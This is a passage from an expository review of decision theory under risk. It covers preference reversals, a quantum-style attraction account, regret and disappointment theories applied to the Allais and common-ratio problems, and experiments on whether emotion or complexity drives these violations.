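O'Donoghue and his co-authors collected 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions about error, only 20% of the results differed significantly from what stable preferences allow. They then turned to the two valuation experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and stated values. Using this richer data and assuming that tastes and errors are normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of observations. But people were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when stating values in the other half.

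These results weaken the case that counts of reversals prove anything about preferences, but they explain the prices less well. Errors that average zero cannot raise the average price of a long shot, so the extra $3.56 in the first experiment would have to reflect what the long shots were really worth to those students. That is hard to believe, because the students turned them down in about half of their choices.

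### One problem, three tasks

Asking people directly about their feelings can help test whether feelings explain the difference between choosing and pricing. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, gave 158 students Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem with imaginary dollar prizes. Lottery A is a sure $3,000, B an 80% chance of $4,000, C a 25% chance of $3,000 and D a 20% chance of $4,000. The students chose between A and B and between C and D, named a minimum selling price for each lottery separately, and rated their feelings about each one on a scale of faces from very sad to very happy.

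The table shows which lotteries ranked higher. The happiness figures are for the 74 students who used a finely graded slider, because a five-point scale produced mostly ties.

| Favoured lotteries | Choosing | Pricing | Happiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C (safer both times) | 34% | 12% | 77% |
| B and D (higher expected payoff both times) | 8% | 28% | 3% |
| A and D (common-ratio pattern) | 47% | 14% | 7% |
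| B and C (reverse pattern) | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| At least one tie | 9% | 37% | 11% |

None of the 158 students showed the common-ratio pattern in all three tasks. Probability weighting predicts the same pattern in each, since a person's weights should not depend on the question. Schneider and Shor prefer a theory in which people judge by feeling when a comparison is easy, as between A and B, and by calculation when it is hard, as between C and D. Students took about 20 seconds to price a lottery and about 10 to rate it, which fits this theory. The times for D fit less well, because choosing between C and D is supposed to require calculation, yet those who chose D took a median of 10 seconds, against 16 for pricing it.

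The ratings are a problem for the attraction account, which explains the common-ratio effect by making A more attractive than B and D more attractive than C. On the slider, 79% of students rated C above D, the opposite of what the account predicts, though the typical difference was small. Perhaps feelings favour the safer lottery both times and matter less in the second choice, but then the attraction factor should shrink without changing sign.

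### The attraction account's calm sellers

Yukalov calculates utility factors of 0.444 for the lottery {4, 8/9} and 0.556 for {40, 1/9}. The likely win has the higher lottery quality, 82.2 against 58.4, so when people choose between the two, the attraction factor adds 0.25 to its utility factor. The predicted share choosing it is 69%, close to the observed 71%. He argues that people judge more objectively and with little emotion when they price lotteries. The attraction factor is then about 0, and the predicted share pricing the likely win higher equals its utility factor, 44%. The observed share was 33%. The account therefore predicts that the majority preference reverses, but it underestimates the share favouring the long shot.

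The table applies the same steps to Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment and to 16 pairs of bets that Tversky and colleagues gave to 198 people. It shows the average shares favoring the likely win.

| Data | Choose it: predicted | Choose it: observed | Price it higher: predicted | Price it higher: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 8/9} against {40, 1/9} | 69% | 71% | 44% | 33% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 6 pairs | 74% | 51% | 49% | 12% |
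| Tversky and colleagues, 16 pairs | 67% | 75% | 45% | 34% |

The pricing predictions are too high in every row. In 14 of the 16 pairs, more people than the utility factors predict priced the long shot higher, whereas the errors should fall on both sides if feeling did not affect pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs are the cleaner test because their expected payoffs were nearly equal. Students priced the long shot higher 88% of the time, when usefulness alone would split the prices about evenly.

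The quality formula also gets one of the 16 choices badly wrong. Between a 94% chance of $4 and a 3% chance of $150, the second bet has the higher quality (166 against 98), so the account predicts that 20% will choose the first. In the experiment, 74% did.

The closest thing to a reply is *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015), which predates Yukalov's review. It cites the finding that people give payoffs more weight when pricing, but still calls pricing the more rational task. It allows the attraction factor to change sign, arguing that people who price lotteries do not feel risk aversion and are drawn to the larger prize. This fits the direction of the errors, but it means that feelings affect prices after all, and the paper does not specify how large that effect is. With the attraction factor at its full 0.25, only 19% of people would price the {4,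 8/9} lottery higher, compared with the observed 33%.

Yukalov and Sornette derive a condition for reversals and report that all 16 pairs satisfy it. Write f₁ and f₂ for the utility factors of the likely win and the long shot, and q and q′ for the attraction factor of the likely win in choosing and in pricing. The condition is

2q′ < f₂ − f₁ < 2q

But they calculate q as the observed share minus f₁. Since f₂ = 1 − f₁, the right-hand inequality then means only that more than half of people chose the likely win, and the left-hand one means that fewer than half priced it higher. The condition is therefore not a test, because every pair in which the majority reverses must satisfy it.

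Their evidence that pricing is more rational is that the average size of the attraction factor was about 0.30 in choosing and 0.12 in pricing. The attraction factor measures how far people depart from the shares that expected payoffs imply, whereas Tversky and colleagues asked whether people's prices agreed with their own choices. The first measure makes pricing look more rational because the long shot had the higher expected payoff in 15 of the 16 pairs, so a person who overprices long shots will usually still rank the two lotteries by expected payoff.

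Schneider and Shor's experiment gives some support to the idea that people price lotteries calmly. The median price of each lottery equaled its expected payoff, and 22 of the 158 students priced all four at their expected payoffs. But the prizes were $3,000 and $4,000, so no very large prize could have distracted the students.

Pricing lotteries in probabilities is a sharper test of the emotional explanation. If people choose emotionally but price calmly, the reversals should remain whether they state a lottery's value in dollars or as a chance of winning. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, the reversals disappeared when people stated the value as a chance of winning.

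## Regret and disappointment as parts of utility

Yukalov's attraction factor applies to an option as a whole, while two older theories adjust the value of each payoff for the feelings it causes. In regret theory, a payoff is worth less if the option the person turned down would have paid more. In disappointment theory, it is worth less if the person expected more from the lottery. Both theories assume that people foresee these feelings and allow for them when they choose.

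### Regret

David Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that expected utility theory may only appear to fail, because money is not a full description of what a person gets. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. If someone receives x when the rejected option would have paid y, the value to them is

m(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

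R is negative when x is the smaller payoff (regret) and zero or positive when x is the larger one (rejoicing). The person averages m over everything that could happen and picks the option with the higher average. If R grows in proportion to the difference in utility, the ranking is the same as in expected utility theory, so regret has to grow faster than that for the theory to make different predictions.

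To apply this to the Allais choices, let the utilities of 0, 1 and 5 million be 0, 1 and 1.2. Suppose the person never rejoices, and regret subtracts three times the square of the shortfall in utility. Someone who chose B and drew ticket 1 gets nothing when A would have paid a million, so the value of that outcome is 0 − 3 × 1² = −3.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
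| A | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.988 |
| B | −3 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.980 |
| C | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.098 |
| D | −3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.090 |

This person chooses A and C, so regret does not produce the Allais pattern. On tickets 12 to 100 both options pay the same amount, so there is nothing to regret and the size of that amount does not affect the choice. When the same ticket determines the payoff of both options, regret theory satisfies the sure-thing principle.

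The pattern appears if the person imagines a separate draw for each lottery. A is certain, so the first choice stays the same. But now there is an 8.9% chance that C pays nothing when D would have paid 5 million, in which case regret lowers utility by 3 × 1.2² = 4.32. The averages become −0.28 for C and −0.18 for D, so the person chooses A and D.

*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) shows that when the draws are separate, this explanation works only if getting nothing instead of 5 million causes more regret than getting nothing instead of 1 million and getting 1 million instead of 5 million combined. Their version also explains why the pattern fades at low stakes. With logarithmic utility and one particular regret function, a person takes the sure million only if their wealth is below about $21,000. For prizes of a few dollars, the same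 person takes B and D. The wealth limit depends heavily on how steeply regret grows, and ranges from about 10 cents to $333,000.

### Choosing in circles

Regret theory also allows circular preferences, because an option's value depends on what the person compares it with. Suppose three events are equally likely, and $10, $20 and $30 have utilities of 1, 2 and 3.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
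|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Z | $10 | $30 | $20 |

Choosing X over Y risks one large regret, in event 3, where the shortfall of 2 lowers utility by 12. Choosing Y over X risks two small regrets that lower utility by 3 each, so the person prefers Y to X. For the same reason, they prefer Z to Y and X to Z.

X, Y and Z are identical as lotteries, since each gives an equal chance of $10, $20 or $30. The person would choose Y over X even if Y paid $1 less in every event, although X would then stochastically dominate Y.

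Lichtenstein and Slovic showed their subjects how such a cycle could drain them of money. But Loomes and Sugden say in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that, in a more general version of the theory, a person with circular preferences between pairs does not get caught in an endless cycle. Regret depends on the options available, so offering all three at once changes the comparison. In this example the three options are symmetrical, and someone who compared each with the other two would have no reason to favour any of them. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan prove that if the draws are separate, one family of regret functions based on exponentials keeps preferences transitive.

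### Disappointment

In Bell's disappointment theory (1985), people compare a payoff with the average payoff of the lottery they chose, and the rejected option plays no part. Payoffs below the average bring disappointment in proportion to the shortfall, and payoffs above it bring elation. Loomes and Sugden's 1986 version applies the correction to utility and lets it grow by less than in proportion. A simple version with utility is

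V(L) = μ − k × (average shortfall below μ)

where μ is the lottery's expected utility and k is the strength of disappointment minus the strength of elation. One number is enough for both feelings because the average shortfall below μ always equals the average surplus above it.

With the same utilities as before, B has μ = 0.12 + 0.89 = 1.01. Getting nothing (a 1% chance) falls 1.01 short of this, and getting a million (an 89% chance) falls 0.01 short, so the average shortfall is 0.0101 + 0.0089 = 0.019. A is worth 1 and can't disappoint, so the person prefers A if 1.01 − 0.019k is below 1, which means k is above about 0.53. D has μ = 0.12, so getting nothing falls 0.12 short, about an eighth as far as in B. The person prefers D to C if k is below about 0.99. Anyone with k between about 0.53 and 0.99 shows the Allais pattern, even when the same ticket determines the outcome of both options.

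If utility equals money, k must be between 1.08 and 1.11. But when k is above 1, a small enough chance of winning a prize is worth less than nothing, so this version needs utility that rises more slowly as money increases.

Faruk Gul's 1991 theory avoids this problem by comparing payoffs with the value of the lottery itself. As Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, restate it, that value is the number v at which

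average elation above v = (1 + δ) × average disappointment below v

When δ is 0, v is the expected utility. When δ is positive, disappointments count for more than elations of the same size. A is worth 1. At v = 1, B's elation is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 and its disappointment, before it is weighted by 1 + δ, is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. B is therefore worth less than A if δ is above 1. D is better than C for every positive δ, so with these utilities everyone whose δ is above 1 chooses A and D.

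Gul's theory also explains the common-ratio effect. If utility equals money, anyone whose δ is above 1/3 takes the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. This explanation depends on what people compare their payoffs with. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, measure disappointment from the best payoff the lottery could have given, and their version cannot produce the effect.

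Bellini and colleagues also show that the same value can come from learning. If someone keeps a running estimate of an option's value and revises it 1 + δ times as strongly after a bad surprise as after a good one, the estimate tends towards Gul's v. A good fit between Gul's model and people's choices therefore does not establish that they anticipated disappointment.

### What the experiments measured

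Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, pointed out that the usual experiments on expected utility theory were poor tests of regret. A direct test keeps the two lotteries the same and changes only which of their payoffs occur together. Starmer and Sugden (1989), in *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, ran such a test on common-ratio problems with real gains and losses. Several experiments of this kind found apparent regret effects.

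Changing which payoffs occur together usually also changes the table that people see. When one ticket settles both options, the second Allais choice fits in three columns. Separate draws need four, and the riskier lottery's top prize then appears in two columns instead of one, as does the safer lottery's smallest payoff. If people give more weight to payoffs they see more often, the riskier lottery looks better with separate draws, as regret theory also predicts. In *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) called this an event-splitting effect and noted that earlier experiments had not controlled for it. When they controlled for it, the regret effects became much weaker and were no longer statistically significant. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, also found that event splitting explained most of the apparent regret.

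Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, repeated the comparison with 296 students in Beijing, who made choices in three Allais problems for real money. They mainly tested salience theory, in which people pay most attention to events where the payoffs differ sharply. For choices between two options, it makes the same predictions as regret theory. Half the students saw the usual tables, with three columns for a shared draw and four for separate draws. The other half saw five columns for both kinds of draw.

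With five columns, switching from a shared draw to separate draws raised the excess of the Allais pattern over the reverse pattern by 11 percentage points in one problem, left it almost unchanged in another, and lowered it by 14 points in the third, for an average change of about −1 point. Letting the number of columns vary added 34 points. Regret theory also predicts no excess when the draw is shared, but with five columns the excess was 11 to 16 points in each problem.

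The effect of event splitting depends on how the choice is displayed. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an online experiment with 400 people that split the column in which the safer option paid more. The first split raised the share choosing that option by about 19.5 points, a second added 6 or 7, and moving part of the split column to the far right of the table reduced the effect by about 9. But in an experiment by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger, described in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), people valued a 60% chance of a prize almost exactly the same when it was shown as two 30% chances. Foreseen regret or disappointment does not explain the effects of splitting, since the number of columns does not change what a person could have won.

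The evidence on circular choices is more favourable to regret theory. *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998) reports four experiments that replicated the cycles the theory predicts, and concludes that event splitting did not cause them. Humphrey's *Non-transitive Choice* (1998) disputes this, arguing that event splitting best explains why the cycles in those data depended on how the experimenters presented the problems. Tversky and colleagues found that only 10% of the preference reversals they classified were circular, so regret can explain few of them.

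Disappointment theories do not depend on which payoffs occur together, so these experiments do not test them, but the 2026 valuation experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues does. On average, its participants valued a 50% chance of $38 the same as a sure $15. If we treat the average answers as one person's and use money as utility, this gives k ≈ 0.42 in the simple version and δ ≈ 0.53 in Gul's. Both theories then predict the other two answers with no free parameters left.

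| Top prize that makes the lotteries equally good | Simple version | Gul | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the prize, against a 20% chance of $15 | $32 | $31 | $33 |
| 10% chance of the prize and 80% of $15, against a sure $15 | $40 | $38 | $29 |

The predictions are good for the common-ratio problem in the first row, but both are far too high for the Allais problem in the second. Gul's theory must give $38 there whatever the person's utility function or δ, because if two lotteries have the same v, the equation also balances at v for any mixture of them. People instead preferred the mixture to both the sure sum and the gamble.

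### Feelings about outcomes or about options

In the Allais problem, regret and disappointment come mainly from the 1% chance of nothing, so they should fade as that chance shrinks. Suppose it falls to 0.01%, and the chance of a million in B rises to 89.99%. With the utilities above, Gul's theory predicts that people refuse B only if δ is above 199. In the method of Yukalov and Yukalova, the feeling applies to the whole lottery and stays the same size. B's quality rises only to 28.4, below A's 30, so A keeps its 25 points and the predicted share taking the sure million stays at 67%. This experiment would clearly distinguish between the theories, but nobody seems to have run it.

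Attaching feelings to options handles the Ellsberg problem better than regret or disappointment theory does. In the three-colour urn, yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair, so it can't cause regret, and regret theory predicts consistent choices, which many people don't make. Disappointment theory needs probabilities to calculate what a person expects, and no single set of probabilities fits the popular choices. The attraction factor can fit them by being negative for the bets with unknown odds, though the principle used to justify the negative sign comes close to restating the result.

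The older theories also need more measurement than Yukalov's account, which fixes the size of the feeling in advance for everyone. For regret, a researcher has to estimate u and the regret function, and know whether the person imagines one draw or two. Laciana and Weber chose their parameters so that their formulas would produce the Allais pattern, so the pattern can't also count as evidence for those formulas. Gul's theory needs less. Bellini and colleagues show that δ can be calculated from a single comparison, before the rest of the utility function is known. The researcher finds a payoff whose utility is halfway between those of a good and a bad payoff, then finds the probability P of getting the good one instead of the bad one that makes the gamble as attractive as the halfway payoff. Then δ = (2P − 1)/(1 − P), so someone who needs a 75% chance has a δ of 2.

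One person with consistent preferences can refute Gul's theory by preferring a mixture of two lotteries they find equally good to either lottery alone. It counts against regret theory if choices stay the same when an experimenter changes only which payoffs occur together, and in Beijing they stayed roughly the same on average. The attraction account predicts a specific share of people choosing each option, so a large enough sample can refute it but one person's choices cannot.

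### Can foreseen feelings make the Allais choices rational?

Someone who took B and won nothing might spend years thinking about the million they gave up. If so, "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is a worse outcome than "nothing", and avoiding it is as sensible as avoiding any other harm. With the utilities above, expected utility theory recommends both A and D if the regretful outcome has a utility below −1, meaning that it is further below an ordinary nothing than a million is above it. On this view, the person obeys the axioms, and seems to violate them only because the economist left regret out of the description of the outcomes.

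The standard objection is that this defence works for any choice. Suppose someone prefers f to g, g to h and h to f. If we count "f when g was available" and "f when h was available" as different outcomes, these preferences are no longer circular. Tversky warned in 1975 that without some limit on such redescriptions "the theory becomes empty", both as a description of choice and as advice.

Some redescriptions of outcomes are still reasonable. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a person takes the middle one of three slices of cake, but takes the smaller one when only the two smaller slices are on offer. The person thinks it rude to take the largest slice, which explains choices that would otherwise look inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing between outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier, another philosopher, objected that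 such a preference might make a choice look rational without being the person's actual reason for it.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine what happens when a theory includes these feelings consistently. The usual defence mentions only the regret of ending up with nothing, but a regretful person who took A would also regret missing 5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Once the regret on every ticket is counted, the two choices again have the same answer, so regret theory keeps the sure-thing principle but does not produce the Allais pattern. Disappointment theory produces the pattern, but only by comparing payoffs across different tickets, which violates the principle.

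The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still prefer to keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that a utility function for material goods alone, with a revised rule, may be more convenient for some purposes. The simple disappointment formula formally fits this plan, because it is an ordinary average over payoffs that include their disappointment. But the feeling changes whenever any part of the lottery changes, so the independence axiom rules out almost nothing. The constraint has to come from the formula for the feeling, which can be wrong, as Gul's was for the mixture.

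Whether the feeling justifies the choice also depends on which theory describes the person. Gul's theory of disappointment meets all three of Allais's conditions for rationality, so a person who feels disappointment and expects to keep feeling it can choose A and D without failing Allais's test. Regret over a shared draw can lead to circular preferences and to choosing a dominated lottery, so it can fail Allais's test even though it was supposed to defend his choices.

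## Whether feelings cause the violations

Theories of regret and disappointment fit some of the violations, but people could make the same choices without feeling either emotion. To show that a feeling causes a choice, experimenters have to change the feeling and see whether the choice changes, or at least measure both. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argued that the feelings people have at the moment of deciding often diverge from their own judgement of the odds and payoffs. Regret theory treats a foreseen feeling as one more consequence to weigh, whereas dread at the moment of choice could push people away from the option they judge to be better.

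### Kisses, shocks and side effects

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared outcomes that arouse strong feelings with sums of money. They asked some students to imagine choosing either $50 or a meeting and kiss with their favourite film star, and 70% chose the money. When other students chose between a 1% chance of each, 65% chose the chance of the kiss.

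Expected utility theory is inconsistent with this switch if the two groups have similar tastes, because if u(50) is greater than u(kiss), then 0.01u(50) is also greater than 0.01u(kiss). The usual form of probability weighting does not explain the switch either, because both options get the same weight, w(0.01). The attraction account also fails, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the utility factors and the order of the lottery qualities unchanged, so the formula predicts the same split in both groups. The experiment had 40 students, 20 in each group, so the size of the switch is uncertain.

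Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked what people would pay to avoid something bad. For a $20 loss, the median price rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For a short, painful electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. They concluded that the weighting curve bends more for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. The mere possibility of a shock is frightening, and raising its probability adds little to the fear.

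These experiments concern risk in general, not the Allais problem, but a more strongly bent curve would make the Allais pattern more likely. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight about 10 times as much as lowering it from 11% to 10%. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.61, it reduces the weight about 27 times as much. If a million dollars arouses stronger feelings than a dollar, this could help explain why the Allais pattern strengthens as the stakes grow.

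Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, improved on the design by matching the outcomes separately for each person. In their first study, 40 students in Basel said how much extra they would pay for a medicine without a particular side effect. They then chose between medicines with different chances of side effects, and between lotteries that replaced the side effects with the amounts they had named.

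Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One medicine has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the second medicine is better on average. Someone who ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse side effect takes the first medicine.

If the students had chosen based only on these values and the odds, they would have made the same choices in both versions, but they switched 46% of the time. Students switched 37% of the time in a second study, which used hotel amenities such as a sea view with 80 students, and 43% of the time in a third, which repeated the test with side effects with 96 students. Pachur and colleagues then checked which simple rule best described each student's choices.

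| Study | Best described by expected value: money | Best described by expected value: strong feelings | Best described by ignoring probabilities: money | Best described by ignoring probabilities: strong feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 students | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Hotel amenities, 80 students | 94% | 59% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects, 96 students | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |

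Random answers are an unlikely explanation, since the share of students who fit neither rule was about the same in both versions. The students also rated every side effect as more upsetting than paying the amount they had named to avoid it.

In the third study, students had to click on boxes to see the payoffs and probabilities. They looked at probabilities 5.5 times per problem when the outcomes were sums of money and 4.0 times when they were side effects. But they also looked at side effects less often than at sums of money, 4.5 times instead of 5.6, so the share of clicks that went to probabilities fell only from 50% to 47%. The clicks are therefore weaker evidence of neglecting probabilities than the students' choices are.

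People may also neglect the probabilities of side effects because side effects, unlike sums of money, have no number attached. They can multiply a loss of 20 francs by its 15% probability, but a 15% chance of fever gives them no amount to multiply. We can't tell from the affect ratings whether this or feeling explains the neglect, because every outcome that aroused stronger feelings also lacked a number.

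Ignoring probabilities would produce some of the violations. Someone who compares the worst payoffs first, and the best payoffs if the worst are equal, would take Allais's sure million, since the alternative might pay nothing, and then take the 10% chance of 5 million over the 11% chance of 1 million. This person would also show the common-ratio pattern. But they would choose a 45% chance of 6,000 over a 90% chance of 3,000, and 86% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose the 90% chance.

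The evidence on probability weighting is also mixed. Pachur and colleagues found a more strongly bent curve for side effects than for money, but no difference between hotel amenities and money. The Allais prizes are gains, like the amenities, so the results for amenities are the closer comparison.

### Damaged brains and sweating hands

Nathalie Camille and colleagues studied regret in 2004 by comparing healthy people with patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. Participants chose between two wheels of fortune, on which they could win or lose 50 or 200 units, and rated how they felt about the result. Sometimes they saw only their own wheel's result, and sometimes the other wheel's as well.

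Healthy people who won 50 felt bad if they saw that the other wheel would have paid 200. Over many rounds, they began to avoid choices they might regret. The patients reported no regret and did not learn to avoid it. This supports the assumption in regret theory that people foresee regret and act on it, at least when they will see what they missed. But the wheels did not form Allais pairs and had known odds, so the study does not show that people without regret would choose consistently in either the Allais or the Ellsberg problem.

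In 2005, Ming Hsu and colleagues studied choices much closer to the Ellsberg problem. They scanned the brains of people choosing between sure sums and bets with known or unknown odds. Some bets were on the colour of a card from a deck whose mix of colours the person did or did not know. Others were on facts about familiar or unfamiliar places, such as the temperature in New York or Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan. The orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region that responds to threats, were more active when information was missing.

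The amygdala also responds to things that are new or important, so activity there does not prove that people were afraid. The second half of the study provides the most direct evidence that a brain region involved in emotion contributes to the Ellsberg pattern. Unlike patients with damage elsewhere, patients with orbitofrontal damage were insensitive to the degree of ambiguity in their choices. But they were also insensitive to risk, so the damage may have weakened their caution in general, or their ability to value options at all, rather than a specific unease about unknown odds.

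Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2016) measured arousal through skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Participants chose whether to gamble when the odds were known and when they were partly hidden. When the odds were partly hidden, more aroused people gambled more, even after the researchers allowed for how much each gamble was worth to the person. If arousal reflected fear of unknown odds, they should have gambled less. With known odds, arousal reduced gambling only when the gamble was very risky.

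This counts against a simple version of the emotional explanation of the Ellsberg problem, in which people avoid unknown odds because the odds make them uneasy. But skin conductance measures the strength of a feeling and cannot distinguish fear from excitement, so the aroused participants may have been looking forward to winning. The difference matters for the attraction account, because it gives unknown odds a fixed negative sign, which does not allow for excitement.

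### The same distortions without risk

The main rival explanation is that lotteries are hard to evaluate, and people respond with rough shortcuts. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk while keeping the difficulty. In the main experiment, 184 people put a value on sets of 100 boxes of money. One set had 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the person received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which for this set is $22.50 for certain.

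A mirror is worth exactly what it pays, so any other valuation loses money. Dread of ending up with nothing gives no reason to undervalue it. Yet people valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries:

- Likely gains were worth less to them than the average payoff, and unlikely gains more.
- For losses, both patterns reversed.
- People demanded more than $10 of gain to offset $10 of loss at even odds, even when a mirror could not lose them money.

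The first two patterns, together known as the fourfold pattern, were about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the third, loss aversion, was about 80% as strong. People who distorted mirrors more also distorted lotteries more (the correlation was 0.62), and 75% of participants said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem properly. Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference.

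Raising the stakes fivefold and using a student sample reduced the distortions. The fourfold pattern weakened in both lotteries and mirrors. It was then 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

If distortions this large appear without risk, fear of risk cannot be their whole cause. The result matters for the Allais problem because the fourfold pattern is the main evidence for probability weighting, the leading alternative to an emotional explanation. But Oprea did not test Allais pairs, and the Ellsberg urns have no such mirror, because the average payoff of an urn with unknown contents is unknown.

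### Complexity or confusion

In a 2025 comment on Oprea's paper, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues re-analysed the data and argued that the experiment had confused people. They point out that 75% of participants made at least one mistake on the questions that checked whether they understood the tasks. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, while the median valuations of lotteries still showed the fourfold pattern.

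Simonsohn gives more of the evidence on the blog Data Colada. About 21% of participants gave valuations that violate stochastic dominance, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who made no mistakes on the questions, the figure was 12.4%.

Careless answers can also produce the fourfold pattern. The correct value of the mirror with 10 full boxes is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so random answers will usually be too high. The correct value of the mirror with 90 full boxes is $22.50, near the top, so random answers will usually be too low. A later critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 boxes of $25, and that the distortions come mainly from these subjects.

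Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) argues that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, who made fewer mistakes as they went along. It also shows that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no mistakes on these questions, the average valuations of mirrors still deviated from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of the errors went that way. Errors in valuing mirrors and lotteries also remained correlated.

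The two sides' figures are compatible. The typical person who understands mirrors values them correctly, and a sizeable minority err, mostly in one direction. But carelessness would produce errors in the same direction, and careless people would make them with both mirrors and lotteries. So we cannot tell from the average and the correlation whether people share a systematic shortcut or simply pay little attention. The gap between lotteries and mirrors among people who made no mistakes is the part of the pattern that confusion explains least well.

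### The common-ratio effect without risk

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, applied the same idea to one of the violations. In one of their common-ratio problems, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, or between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. The risk-free version turned the probabilities into multipliers, so people chose between $23 and 0.8 × $30, or between 0.2 × $23 and 0.16 × $30, with the result paid for certain. The second option is worth more in both risk-free pairs, so choosing the first is a mistake.

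The table shows the common-ratio effect, measured as how much more often people chose the safer option, or its risk-free counterpart, before the scaling than after. The first two rows come from an experiment with 999 people and the third from one with 300. The last three come from an experiment with 1,200 people, which used tickets in a format like Oprea's boxes.

| Condition | Lotteries (points) | Risk-free tasks (points) |
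|---|---|---|
| People described the options after all their choices | 17 | 14 |
| People described the options before each choice | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder that the task involved no risk | 14 | 8 |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 14 | 4 |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 10 | 2 |
| Oprea's format, people with no comprehension errors | 16 | 0 |

The common-ratio effect in the risk-free tasks shrank when people had a better chance of noticing that there was no risk, while the effect in lotteries changed much less. When people described the options before each choice, they mistook 12% of the risk-free tasks for risky ones. The effect was 23 points in those tasks and 4 points in the others. This weakens the evidence in the first row that the common-ratio effect is mostly a mistake.

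In the experiment with 300 people, 82% said they had made calculations in the risk-free tasks, compared with 48% in the lotteries. If about half the people choosing between lotteries did not calculate, the common-ratio effect is hard to explain as the same calculation error in both tasks.

Bernheim and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each choice. If the effect came from people struggling with the problem, it should have been strongest when they were unsure. The effect was −15 points, the reverse of the usual pattern, among lottery choices made with confidence below 50 out of 100, and +19 points among the rest. Many of the people who took the safer option therefore felt sure that they wanted it.

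### Why risk itself is hard to think about

Researchers disagree about what low confidence means. Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident about a choice between lotteries. In half of the cases, the top-rated reason was that they could not know what they would get. Bernheim and colleagues took this to mean that people had answered a question about the quality of their decision as if it were about luck.

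Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, asked 206 new people a follow-up question. Of those who gave the same top reason, 74% said that not knowing the outcome made it hard to tell which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber also examined 948 choices between a sure sum and a lottery. People had faced each choice five times, and they contradicted themselves more when the lottery's payoffs varied more (correlation 0.53).

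If risk makes a decision harder, removing it removes both the fear and the difficulty of weighing several possible outcomes. Either could explain the 16 points that appear in lotteries but not in risk-free tasks. So the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues rule out confusion and bad arithmetic as the main causes of the common-ratio effect in their lotteries, but they do not show that the cause is emotional.

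Difficulty can also produce contradictions that are hard to attribute to feelings. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, asked 252 people to value lotteries such as a 20% chance of $24 and a 16% chance of $30. Which of the two came out higher depended on the units in which people expressed the value:

| How people expressed the value | Lottery that most people valued more highly |
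|---|---|
| A sum of money to win with a 20% chance | 20% chance of $24 |
| A sum of money to win with a 50% chance | 16% chance of $30 |
| A chance of winning $30 | 16% chance of $30 |
| A chance of winning $40 | 20% chance of $24 |

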